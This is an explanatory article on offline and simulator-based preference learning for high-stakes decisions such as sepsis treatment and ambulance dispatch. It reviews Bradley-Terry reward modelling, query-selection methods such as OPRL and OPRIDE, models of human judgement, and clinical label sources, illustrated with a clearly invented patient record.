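# Offline and simulator-based preference learning where online exploration is unsafe

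## Reward learning when no policy can be tried out

Offline preference learning is a family of methods for training a program to make sequences of decisions when real-world trials are not allowed and no numerical score for success is available. The program learns from records of past decisions or from a simulator, and people supply the missing score by comparing one course of events with another. The obvious settings are intensive care, ambulance dispatch and firefighting, where experts can often tell a well-handled case from a badly handled one, but an untested rule could kill someone.

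The methods grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each, and adjusts its choices to collect more of it. The program usually tries these actions live. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, lists settings where it can't. A robot cannot crash thousands of times, for example, and a medical system cannot try arbitrary treatments. Offline reinforcement learning therefore trains only on a fixed set of past experience. The program must then estimate the consequences of actions that the data barely contain, which the survey calls the "central danger" of the approach. Preference learning adds a second difficulty because the reward is also an estimate, and it is unclear what can be known about a learned reward that nobody has checked by acting on it.

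### A patient and an ambulance

Take a patient who arrives at an emergency department in septic shock, which is dangerously low blood pressure caused by an infection. Doctors can run fluid into a vein, start a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), or do both, and an hour later they look at the patient and decide again. The *state* is the situation at the moment of decision: blood pressure, urine output, the fluid given so far. The *action* is what the doctors do. A *trajectory* is the whole course of events, states and actions in order:

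$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$$

A hospital database always records a summary of the patient's state. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study of steroid treatment, acknowledges that its recorded state only approximates the patient's condition and that a 24-hour decision interval may miss a rapid collapse.

Ambulance dispatch has the same structure. The state includes the open calls and each vehicle's location. In *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025), an action assigns an ambulance either to an emergency or to a new waiting location, and the next state depends on that assignment and on any calls that arrive in the meantime. An ambulance on its way to one call cannot answer the next, so the quality of a dispatch also depends on the calls that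 follow.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$. One example is "send the closest available ambulance", which *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026) implements along with others. For every emergency, the paper's simulator records which ambulance served it, how long the response took and when the crew became free.

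*Logged data* are trajectories recorded while people or an earlier system made the decisions, and the *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced them. People rarely write this policy down. In a hospital, it combines the habits of every doctor on shift, and an analyst has to estimate it from the doctors' recorded decisions.

The *reward* $r(s,a)$ scores an action in a state, and the *total reward* of a trajectory is the sum, $R(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$. A policy's *value* is the average total reward of the trajectories it would produce. The ambulance study could directly target a low mean response time, but no such number is readily available for the septic patient.

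### From comparisons to a reward

People who cannot put a number on a course of treatment can often still say which of two went better. Such a judgement is a *preference label*, and a *reward model* is a function fitted to many of them. The link between labels and reward is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}}$$

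The left side is the chance that a person prefers the first trajectory. If the two totals are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to about 73% if the first total is higher by 1, about 88% if it is higher by 2, and about 95% if it is higher by 3. Chess ratings convert a gap in points into the odds of a win in the same way. Fitting the reward model means searching for the function $r$ that makes people's labels as probable as possible.

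The formula depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' total rewards. Totals of 3 and 1 predict the same 88% as totals of 103 and 101, so comparisons cannot determine the reward of any single trajectory. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) therefore measure a policy's reward against the average of a reference set of trajectories. They also allow the reward to depend on the whole trajectory and not just on its individual steps, which seems closer to how a clinician would judge an illness.

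The formula generously assumes that people's mistakes vanish as the gap between two trajectories grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) instead allowed for a 10% chance that any answer from its labellers was random.

### What the online loop corrects

Christiano and colleagues also set out the loop that later work on preferences starts from, in which three processes run at once. The first runs the current policy and updates it with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to increase predicted reward. The second selects pairs of short clips of the policy's recent behaviour and asks a person to choose the better clip in each pair. The third refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the policy then trains on the new reward. The tasks were simulated robots and Atari games, the clips lasted a second or two, and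 contractors needed three to five seconds per answer. With 700 labels, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight robot tasks.

The repetition matters because the policy keeps moving. A reward model fitted to early clips is accurate, at best, about early behaviour. As the policy changes, it produces situations that no labelled clip contains, and there the reward model extrapolates. Where the extrapolation is too high, training pushes the policy towards exactly those situations, since high predicted reward is all that training looks for. In the loop, the next batch of clips then shows them, somebody marks them down, and the error goes away. (Where it is too low the policy simply stays away, and the mistake can last.)

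Christiano and colleagues tested reward learning with all the labels gathered at the start of training, and the results were poor. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to bizarre behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, some policies learned not to lose points but never learned to score any, so they repeated the same volley endlessly. Human error did not cause these failures, because the labels were simulated and followed the game's real score exactly. They concluded that feedback has to be collected throughout training.

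More labels on the first policy's outputs may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which studies language models, argues that a reward model fitted to those outputs can steer training to the wrong policy even with unlimited labels. The argument applies when the reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, because the best fit on one policy's outputs is then not the best fit on another's. This limitation probably applies to any reward about patients. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical result. Extra preference data improve the fit on the kind of outputs already labelled, while data collected closer to what the new policy produces reduce the mismatch between the labelled outputs and the new policy's.

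### What stays uncertain without it

Nobody can run this loop on patients in septic shock. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives intensive care as its leading example, since a wrong or badly timed dose can lead to severe complications or death.

Hospitals do test treatments on patients, but a trial takes far more time and oversight than an iteration of a learning loop. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,000 adults at 51 sites in three countries either to restricted fluid with an early vasopressor or to more fluid with a later one. Ethics boards approved the protocol, an independent committee reviewed the outcomes of the first 500 patients, and recruitment ran from October 2021 to November 2025. The median patient in each group spent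 76 of the following 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs occurred in 0.6% of the early-vasopressor group and 5.0% of the other group. *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*, from the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand, which coordinated the trial in that country, reports similar survival at 90 days.

The trial took four years to compare just two strategies, and doctors had no good grounds beforehand to think either was worse. An ethics board could not assume the same of a newly trained policy, which may depart from usual practice at every hour of a patient's stay. Training in a loop with patients would also require a new trial after every revision of the policy.

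Each round of online learning shows what new actions lead to and what people think of the results. Offline, the learner can't try new actions, so both remain unknown.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, notes that records show what clinicians chose to do, not what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Clinicians also act on things that never reach the record, such as an overall impression of how ill someone looks. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences in this setting, adds that errors compound when no one can collect corrective data, because one wrong prediction leads to a state that the data cover even less well, and the next prediction starts from there.

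Defining a reward requires value judgments that trial data cannot settle. Peake and colleagues scored a death as zero days out of hospital, the same score a survivor would get after spending all 90 days in hospital. As a check, they reran the analysis with death scored as minus one, which puts the two patients one day apart. Another such judgment is how many cases of fluid on the lungs early vasopressors would have to prevent to justify the extra demand for intensive-care beds they may bring. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, a systematic review of 46 studies, lists the definition of reward among the field's remaining challenges.

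*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) examines the specialists who decide whether an emergency call needs a critical-care team. The study found no objective "ground truth" for any of the decision steps in historic outcome data. Whether the team ended up giving critical care doesn't establish whether the dispatch was good, because the dispatcher decided on different information from the team on the scene. A patient may also benefit from having the team aboard on the way to hospital even if it never intervenes, and in the records that case looks the same as a wasted trip.

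Pace and colleagues' bound on how far a learned policy can fall short of the best one is a sum of two terms. The first comes from errors in predicting what follows an action. It shrinks as the number of recorded steps grows, but asking experts for more comparisons does not reduce it. The second comes from errors in the reward and shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

### An invented record of 1,000 patients

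A small made-up set of patient records illustrates the gaps. Each patient is either mild or severe on arrival and receives one of three treatments. A course of treatment is "good" if the patient leaves hospital alive and without lasting harm.

| Treatment | Mild cases | Good courses | Severe cases | Good courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids | 700 | 616 (88%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Early vasopressor | 40 | 38 (95%) | 150 | 75 (50%) |
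| High-dose vasopressor | 10 | 10 (100%) | 0 | none recorded |
| All | 750 | 664 (89%) | 250 | 115 (46%) |

These numbers are not evidence about sepsis, and they favour early vasopressors more than the real trial's results did. We can still read the behaviour policy from them. Doctors gave fluids to 93% of mild patients and an early vasopressor to 5%. For severe patients, they gave fluids to 40% and an early vasopressor to 60%.

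If severity is ignored, fluids look far better than the early vasopressor, with 656 good courses out of 800 (82%) against 113 out of 190 (59%). Within each severity group, however, the vasopressor leads, by 7 points among mild patients and by 10 among severe ones. Severity affected both the choice of drug and the outcome, which is called *confounding*. The record includes severity here, so an analyst can separate the groups. If doctors had also been reacting to something unrecorded, the table would look the same, and the 7- and 10-point leads could be wrong too.

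The high dose worked for all ten patients who received it, but this is weak evidence that it is better than fluids. If it had the same 88% success rate as fluids in mild cases, it would still work for all ten patients 28% of the time ($0.88^{10} \approx 0.28$). There are no data on the high dose in severe patients.

If experts compare pairs of trajectories from this record, the reward model may learn to give the high dose a high reward, because every high-dose trajectory ended well. No label restricts that reward to mild patients, so a policy trained on it could then give the high dose to every severe patient. That might be right. In an online loop, the outcomes of the first few such patients would show whether it was, but those patients would bear the risk. The offline record contains no severe patients who received the high dose, and more comparisons between its trajectories can't fill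 that gap.

The column of good courses of treatment depends on someone's definition of "good", under which a month in intensive care counts the same as a single night. Preference labels can distinguish the two if the trajectories shown to experts differ in length of stay and the experts agree on how to rank them.

### Labels, reward, policy, test

When no new policy can be tried out, the steps of reward learning run once instead of repeating in a loop. The first step is to collect preference labels on behavior that doesn't come from running a new policy. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replay segments of the logged data, while Pace and colleagues generate trajectories from a learned dynamics model, which is fitted to the logged data and predicts what follows an action. Next, a program fits the reward model to the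 labels with the Bradley-Terry formula. Offline reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the learned reward, usually with some *pessimism*, which means giving low value estimates where *coverage* is thin, that is, where the data contain little of what the policy would do.

The last step is to test the policy, also without deploying it. The usual method is *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates a policy's value from data that another policy produced. The estimate requires a reward function, and if that is the learned one, the test won't detect mistakes in it.

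The record of such tests in intensive care is not encouraging, even where researchers wrote the reward by hand. *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (Otten, Jagesar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 articles and conference papers from the literature up to March 2022. All of the articles reported that the learned policy beat the clinicians, using retrospective data. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high throughout, mainly because of how the policies had been evaluated. Bedside trials remain few. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026), which covered the literature up to November 2025, found ten randomised trials of decision support of any kind, five of them with AI. Two reported fewer deaths, one with a model that predicts sepsis and the other with an early-warning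 system.

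## Learning a reward from comparisons of recorded trajectories

Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL) learns a reward from people's comparisons of segments replayed from logged data. Shin, Brown and Dragan first described the method in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), under the name OPAL, and published a fuller version in 2023. They tested it on mazes and simulated machines, never on medical records. The procedure would be much the same for patients, though, and the tests give some idea of how much can be learned from a few labels.

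### How OPRL works

OPRL starts from logged trajectories with no reward attached.

1. Cut the trajectories into short segments, for example six hours of one patient's treatment.
2. Draw a few pairs of segments at random and ask a person which segment of each pair is better.
3. Fit several reward models to the labels. Shin and colleagues used seven neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights.
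4. Search the segments for the pair on which the models disagree most, ask the person about that pair, and refit the models. Repeat until the budget of questions runs out.
5. Score every step in the logged data with the learned reward, including the great majority of steps that nobody has compared.
6. Train a policy on the scored data with an existing offline reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The fitting uses the Bradley-Terry formula. If a model puts the first segment's total reward 1 higher than the second's, the formula gives a 0.73 chance that an expert prefers the first. The expert's label contributes a factor of 0.73 to the likelihood if the expert prefers the first segment, and 0.27 if not. Programs usually minimise the negative logarithm of the likelihood, called the loss, which is 0.31 for this pair in the first case and 1.31 in the second.

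Suppose ten experts see the same pair and seven prefer the first segment. The total loss is 6.93 if the model scores the segments equally, 6.11 if it scores the first 0.85 higher, and 9.49 if it scores the first 3 higher. The minimum is at 0.85, where the formula gives a 70% chance that an expert prefers the first segment. If all ten experts agree, the loss has no minimum, because a larger gap always lowers it a little. So the labels show how much better one segment is only when people sometimes disagree, or when the same reward has to explain many overlapping comparisons.

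OPRL next shows the person the pair of segments its models disagree on most. If a share $p$ of the models rates the first segment higher, the pair's score is $p(1-p)$, the variance of a yes-or-no vote. With seven models, a 7–0 split scores 0, a 6–1 split scores 0.12 and a 4–3 split scores 0.24, so OPRL shows the person the pair with the 4–3 split.

A vote count ignores how sure each model is. Four models could put the chance at 51% and three at 49%, which is also a 4–3 vote, although every model treats the pair as a toss-up and the answer would barely separate them. Shin and colleagues also tried a score that handles this case, the expected information gain:

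$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to the first segment, $\bar{p}$ is the average over all $M$ models, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that reaches 1 bit at 50%. The toss-up pair scores about 0.0003 bits. If four models were at 95% and three at 5%, the score would be 0.70 bits. The plain vote count did better than information gain on three of the five main tasks, although information gain seems better in theory.

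Once the reward is learned, the rest is ordinary offline reinforcement learning. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) makes the same point in theory. Its algorithm for learning from numerical scores of whole trajectories also works for preferences if the reward is fit with logistic regression instead of ordinary regression. The guarantee assumes that the compared trajectories are independent random draws from the logged data, which is not the case when they are chosen by searching for disagreement.

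### Labels from a formula and labels from people

Most of the labels in the OPRL experiments came from a program that added up the true reward over each segment and always marked the segment with the higher total as better. Shin and colleagues concentrated on tasks where a constant reward produces a poor policy, because a good score on other tasks is little evidence of reward learning.

In the smallest task, a policy pushes a ball through a maze to a fixed target. The dataset contains about a million steps of the ball travelling between random places. With 15 labels, five on random pairs and ten on selected ones, the policy performed nearly as well as one trained with the true reward on every step. A larger maze needed more than 15 labels. Shin and colleagues suspect that comparing stretches of a route is a clumsy way to convey that only the destination matters.

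Fifteen answers is a small number, but the ball task is also simple. The ball's state has four numbers (position and speed in two directions), and the true reward depends on the distance to one point. A simulated running robot has a state of 17 numbers, and after ten rounds of questions and a total of 150 labels, its learning curve still ended below the result with the true reward. A patient's state is larger still, and a clinician's idea of good care is unlikely to reduce to a distance.

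For the orbiting task, the data contained only trips between random grid points in an open arena, and no segment showed a full counter-clockwise circuit. One of the three authors supplied the labels by comparing segments and preferring those that moved counter-clockwise. The resulting policy circled the arena indefinitely, because the data contained every piece of the circuit and offline reinforcement learning can join pieces from different trajectories.

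Shin and colleagues then ran a pilot study with six people. Each compared 100 random pairs from the larger maze, and the reward models trained on 15 of those labels. The labels had to be collected in advance because refitting the seven networks between questions took too long. A policy trained on the true reward scored 134.6 in this maze, and a random policy scored 44.8. With one person's labels, the average score was 119.8 when the 15 pairs were chosen at random and 117.3 when they were chosen by ensemble disagreement. With all 600 labels in one pool, random selection scored 122.5 and disagreement scored 122.6. Every participant also successfully taught the orbit.

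This is decent evidence that untrained people can convey a goal through comparisons. But Shin and colleagues told the participants which goal to teach, so the study doesn't test the harder case, in which people judge and nobody knows the right reward in advance.

It is also weak evidence for choosing questions carefully instead of at random, and the other experiments add little support. In the larger maze with error-free labels, selected pairs averaged 86.4 over three training runs and random pairs averaged 71.6, on a scale where the true reward gives 100. An average that gives less weight to outliers nearly removes the gap, with scores of 91.4 and 90.6. When Shin and colleagues used a different algorithm to train the policy, selection by disagreement scored 54.8 in the small maze and random selection 87.0.

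A more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares several ways of choosing questions on 12 offline tasks. The resulting reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, yet the policies trained on them performed about equally well. A study that reports only accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore leaves open the main question of how well the policy performs.

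### Asking about the policy instead of the reward

One possible reason is that many of a reward model's errors never affect a decision. For example, seven models might disagree wildly about which of two disastrous treatments is worse. A label would settle the question, but no sensible policy would choose either treatment.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, start from this objection to OPRL. Their method also searches the record for pairs, but it looks for disagreement about value, meaning the reward that a good policy could still collect from the situations in a trajectory. After each label, it refits a set of reward models and trains a value function $V_i$ for each. It then selects the pair of trajectories, and the pair of value functions, with the largest

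$$\left| \big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big) \right|$$

Suppose one value function gives the first trajectory 10 and the second 3, while another gives them 4 and 8. The expression is $|(10-4)-(3-8)| = 11$, and the expert's answer will be strong evidence against one of the functions. If the second trajectory's values were 9 and 3, the expression would be $|6-6| = 0$. The value functions would still differ by 6 points on each trajectory, but both would rate the first trajectory 1 point higher than the second, so the expert's answer could not help distinguish them.

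Yang and colleagues report an average score of 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks with ten questions per task, against 30.4 for OPRL. Part of that improvement comes from another change, which gives less weight to future reward where the value estimates vary most. In a separate comparison on seven tasks that varies only how questions are chosen, the average score is 58 with random questions, 57 with OPRL's disagreement rule and 83 with the value-based rule. Two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, account for about two thirds of the value-based rule's lead over random questions, so the benefit probably depends a lot on the task.

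The result fits the six-person study, where choosing questions by disagreement about the reward was no better than choosing them at random. Disagreement about value seems to work better, but it is slow to use because the program retrains the value functions after every answer. Even new reward models took too long for the six participants to wait for.

Value estimates from a hospital record depend on predictions of what follows each treatment. Confounding or too little data can make these predictions wrong, and the method may then choose its questions based on inaccurate estimates.

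### What no comparison of records can settle

All these rules select pairs from the same record. In the invented record of 1,000 patients, no severe patient received the high-dose vasopressor, so no rule can select a pair that includes a severe patient given that dose.

Suppose the reward model stores six numbers, one for each combination of severity and treatment. The labels provide information about five of them, but not about $c$, the reward for giving a severe patient the high dose. No recorded trajectory includes $c in its total, so $c$ does not appear in the likelihood. Setting it to −10, 0 or +10 leaves the fit unchanged. Statisticians call such a quantity *non-identifiable*.

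A neural network doesn't leave the sixth number blank. It fills it in from whatever pattern its structure favours. Say the labels have produced these rewards:

| Treatment | Mild cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Early vasopressor | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| High-dose vasopressor | 2.5 | not determined |

A model that adds an effect of severity to an effect of treatment would assign 0.0 to the last cell, because the reward for the high dose is 1.0 higher than for the early vasopressor in mild cases. The high dose would then be the best option for severe patients. A model that lets the effect of a dose depend on severity could instead assign −4.0, which would make the high dose the worst option. Both models fit every label equally well and would get the same score on any held-out comparisons from this record.

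An ensemble may reveal the problem if its members assign different values to the cell. But they share a structure and a set of labels, so they may assign it the same value, and their agreement would then reflect only what they share.

Restricting the reward to states, as OPRL does, doesn't solve this problem, because the record doesn't show which states the high dose would lead to. The data for the orbiting ball included every move the new policy needed, so the policy only had to put familiar actions in a new sequence. The severe patient, however, would receive an action that nobody has recorded in that situation.

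The theory behind OPRIDE shows the same limit. Like Pace and colleagues' bound, Yang and colleagues' has one term for the logged data and one for the labels. Without constants and logarithms, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{K}}$$

where $N$ is the amount of logged data, $K$ the number of labels and $d$ a measure of how varied the possible rewards are. $C$ measures coverage, and it is at most the largest ratio between how often the target policy would take an action in a situation and how often the data contain it. Doctors gave the high dose to 10 mild patients, 1% of the record. A policy that gives it to all 750 mild patients would do so in 75% of cases, a ratio of 75. For severe patients the ratio is infinite. The bound then promises something only if one assumes that results for other patients and treatments carry over.

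Even when the record is complete, comparisons can leave the reward ambiguous in another way. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out that adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no comparison between segments of equal length, because only differences in total reward count. The constant matters when trajectories can end at different times. For example, a reward of −1 per hour until discharge favours getting patients well quickly. Adding 2 per hour makes the reward +1, so a policy can collect more by keeping patients in hospital. Labels on six-hour segments fit both rewards. In Knox and colleagues' experiments, reward learning failed badly in tasks of varying length until they fixed the constant by other means. For patients, the obvious remedy is to include comparisons between stays of different lengths,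 so that the constant no longer cancels.

### What people judge when they compare

The calculations so far assume that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward. The labels are informative only to the extent that this assumption holds, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

Knox and colleagues describe two short clips of a car near a wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second. Segments of hospital records have the same problem. A patient's readings can be better during six quiet hours of sliding towards shock than during six hours in which doctors rescue the patient.

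Their alternative is that people judge *regret*, or how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. Where the outcome of each action is certain, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best policy would still collect from state $s$. The chance of preferring a segment is again a logistic function, now of how much lower its regret is. Suppose the quiet slide has a total of 0 but takes the patient from a state worth 5 to one worth 2. Its regret is 3. The rescue has a total of −1 and goes from a state worth 2 to one worth 3, so its regret is 0. The usual model predicts that 73% of experts will prefer the slide. The regret model predicts that 95% will prefer the rescue. If experts do think this way and a program fits the usual model to their labels,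 the learned reward will be wrong even though the experts made no mistake.

Knox and colleagues compared the two models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who watched a delivery van move around a grid. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer the person chose. Regret describes the preferences better, but neither model predicts them very well. Both models led to nearly optimal policies when there were plenty of labels, and regret had its clearest advantage when labels were few. The participants had learned the reward beforehand as amounts of money, so the experiment shows how people apply a reward they already know.

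Knox and colleagues also prove that an unlimited number of regret-based labels always determines which policies are best, while total-reward labels don't always do so. But the proof assumes that every possible segment appears in the data, including a severe patient on the high dose, so it doesn't apply when that case is missing. Regret is also harder to use offline, because $V^*$ describes what the best policy would achieve, and nobody has observed that policy.

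Labels are even harder to interpret when outcomes depend on chance. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives either −10 or a prize, with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. An expert who compares outcomes without error will rank the prize above the safe result and the safe result above the loss in both cases, so the labels can't show which action is better. Occasional errors would help in principle, because their frequency depends on the gap in reward. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, the expert prefers the safe result to the prize only about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize is 9 and once in 60,000 if it is 11, so no hospital will collect enough labels to detect the difference.

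The general version of regret avoids this by scoring the decision rather than its result. If the gamble was the right choice, it has zero regret whether or not it pays off. An expert who labels this way must be able to read a chart that ends in death and still judge the treatment correct. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is worded. Anyone collecting labels should probably decide which judgment they want and ask for it explicitly.

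Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, accept that people judge outcomes, and they correct for this afterwards. Their example offers a choice between a gamble that goes well 10% of the time and badly 90% of the time, and a safe action with a neutral result. The four labelled pairs show the good outcome more often than the bad one. When they fitted the usual model 500 times from different random starts, it gave the gamble a higher reward than the safe action in almost half of the runs. Every one of those reward models predicted the labels with 100% accuracy. The error arises because the usual model spreads credit for a good ending over all the steps before it, including the gamble.

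Hindsight preference learning uses people's labels to learn a reward that depends on both an action and what followed it, so the gamble has one reward when it succeeds and another when it fails. A second network, trained on the much larger set of unlabelled records, estimates how likely each future is, and the action's final reward is the average over those futures, weighted by their probabilities. If the gamble is worth +1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails, its reward is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8$, below the safe action's 0.

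Gao and colleagues tested this with labels from people on simulated walking, hopping and hand-manipulation tasks, and with labels computed from the true reward on robot-arm tasks. On a human-labelled task in which a robot hand turns a pen, the hindsight method scored 70.9 and the usual model 14.1. On one of the walking datasets, the usual model scored 69.5 and the hindsight method 64.1. The idea seems to suit medicine because outcomes there depend heavily on luck, but it relies on the recorded futures being representative. If doctors reserved a drug for patients who looked sicker than their charts suggest, the recorded futures after that drug will be too bleak, and the learned reward for giving it will be too low.

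People also have attitudes to risk. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, study what happens when a reward model leaves them out. The standard approach weights each outcome by its probability. Cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice from behavioural economics, instead counts losses more than equal gains and gives small probabilities extra weight. With one of the study's settings, the weighting formula treats a 1% chance as if it were about 8%.

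If an expert thinks like this and the reward model doesn't account for it, the fitted model can reproduce the expert's caution by making the rare disaster about eight times as bad as the expert finds it. That penalty fits the expert's choices about 1% risks but not others, because the same formula treats a 20% chance as about 26%, which is only slightly too high. A policy trained on the inflated penalty would be far too cautious with patients who face a 20% risk whatever anyone does.

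Tung and colleagues simulated a robot moving among pedestrians, along with artificial users who chose between its actions. When the users followed prospect theory, a learner that accounted for this chose substantially better actions than one that didn't. The simpler learner did better when the users weighted outcomes by their undistorted probabilities, because it had less to estimate. The results are preliminary and involve no human participants, so they don't show how risk-averse real experts are.

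The artificial users also chose between actions with 50 simulated outcomes for each, whereas a medical record shows one outcome for one patient. An expert who compares two records sees which patient did better, but not how risky either treatment was.

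## Where preference labels come from in clinical records

Hospitals don't record preference labels, so someone has to produce them. Researchers have proposed four main sources, which differ in whether the labeller knows how the case ended and whether the label compares one patient with another.

| Source | What the judgement compares | Outcome known? | Same patient on both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
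| Clinicians comparing cases | Two outcomes or courses of treatment | Yes | Usually not |
| Discharge summaries | Whole hospital stays, scored one at a time | Yes | No |
| Overrides of a system's advice | The advised action and the clinician's own choice | No | Yes |
| Patients' sketches | Moments in the patient's own past readings | Yes | Yes |

*OMG-RL* (Lim and Lee, 2024) does without preference labels and infers a reward for dosing heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from the doses that clinicians gave. This treats every recorded dose as good practice, so a badly chosen dose raises the reward for that choice just as a well-chosen one does. Preference labels can at least mark some recorded cases as worse than others.

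### Clinicians comparing cases

Preference labels come most directly from clinicians who look at two cases and pick the better one. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) proposes a strict version, in which clinicians compare two outcomes without knowing which treatments produced them. They see a short, fixed summary of the patient instead of the full chart, because some facts affect how well a treatment works but not how to weigh its results. For example, a gene that changes how fast the body clears a drug doesn't affect whether a week on a ventilator is worse than lasting kidney damage.

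Labels of this kind contain only a value judgement, so a clinician's opinion of a drug can't affect them. A separate analysis of the records has to estimate what each treatment does. Confounding can still bias that analysis, but it no longer affects the labels.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), people compare whole policies for allocating donor hearts. Six numbers describe each policy, including the years of life gained per transplant and the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients. Comparing whole policies suits questions of fairness that no single case can show, but someone must first predict the six numbers for an untried policy.

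### Discharge summaries as labels

Expert comparisons are expensive, but hospitals already have written judgements of how each stay went. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) turns these judgements into preference labels using Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR).

The data cover 25,370 intensive-care stays by patients with sepsis at one American hospital, 3,877 of which ended in death. Each trajectory runs from up to 24 hours before the diagnosis to 48 hours after it, in four-hour steps. The state has 48 variables, and an action combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels.

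A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the narrative parts of each discharge summary, along with the length of stay, the initial organ-failure score and whether the patient was on dialysis. It gave each stay a score:

1. The patient died after a rapid or possibly avoidable collapse.
2. The patient died after a long or largely irreversible decline.
3. The patient survived with severe lasting harm or was close to death at discharge.
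4. The patient partly recovered.
5. The patient recovered well.

The language model also rated the summary's relevance, from 0 to 1, by how much it revealed about the treatment of sepsis. One patient came off a vasopressor quickly, received two heart stents and went home. That stay scored 4, with a relevance of 0.82.

CN-PR then pairs stays with different scores and prefers the higher one. If stay $i$ has the higher score $y_i$, and $\eta$ is relevance, the pair adds this loss:

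$$w_{ij}\,\log\!\left(1 + e^{\,m_{ij} - (R(\tau_i) - R(\tau_j))}\right), \qquad w_{ij} = (y_i - y_j)\,\eta_i\,\eta_j, \qquad m_{ij} = m_0 + \alpha\,(y_i - y_j)$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ makes pairs with a clear contrast count for more. A score of 5 against a 2, with relevances of 0.9 and 0.8, has a weight of $3 \times 0.72 = 2.16$, while a 5 against a 4, with relevances of 0.9 and 0.5, has a weight of 0.45. The margin $m_{ij}$ is zero in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With a margin of 3, a pair whose total rewards differ by 3 still has a loss of 0.69, the same as a tie without a margin, so stays with very different scores end up with very different rewards.

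The higher-scoring option in a pair is always labeled as preferred, so the same pair never gets conflicting labels, and CN-PR needs a penalty on large rewards to keep the reward gaps from growing without limit. The size of a gap therefore depends heavily on the margin and the penalty, and it can't be read as the strength of anyone's preference.

### What the scores and the reward measure

Three clinicians among the co-authors scored 150 of the summaries. Agreement between the language model and a clinician averaged 0.910 on quadratic-weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between two clinicians averaged 0.917. The model and a clinician gave exactly the same score 72% of the time, and two clinicians did so 74% of the time. For relevance, the kappas were lower, at 0.661 and 0.684 respectively.

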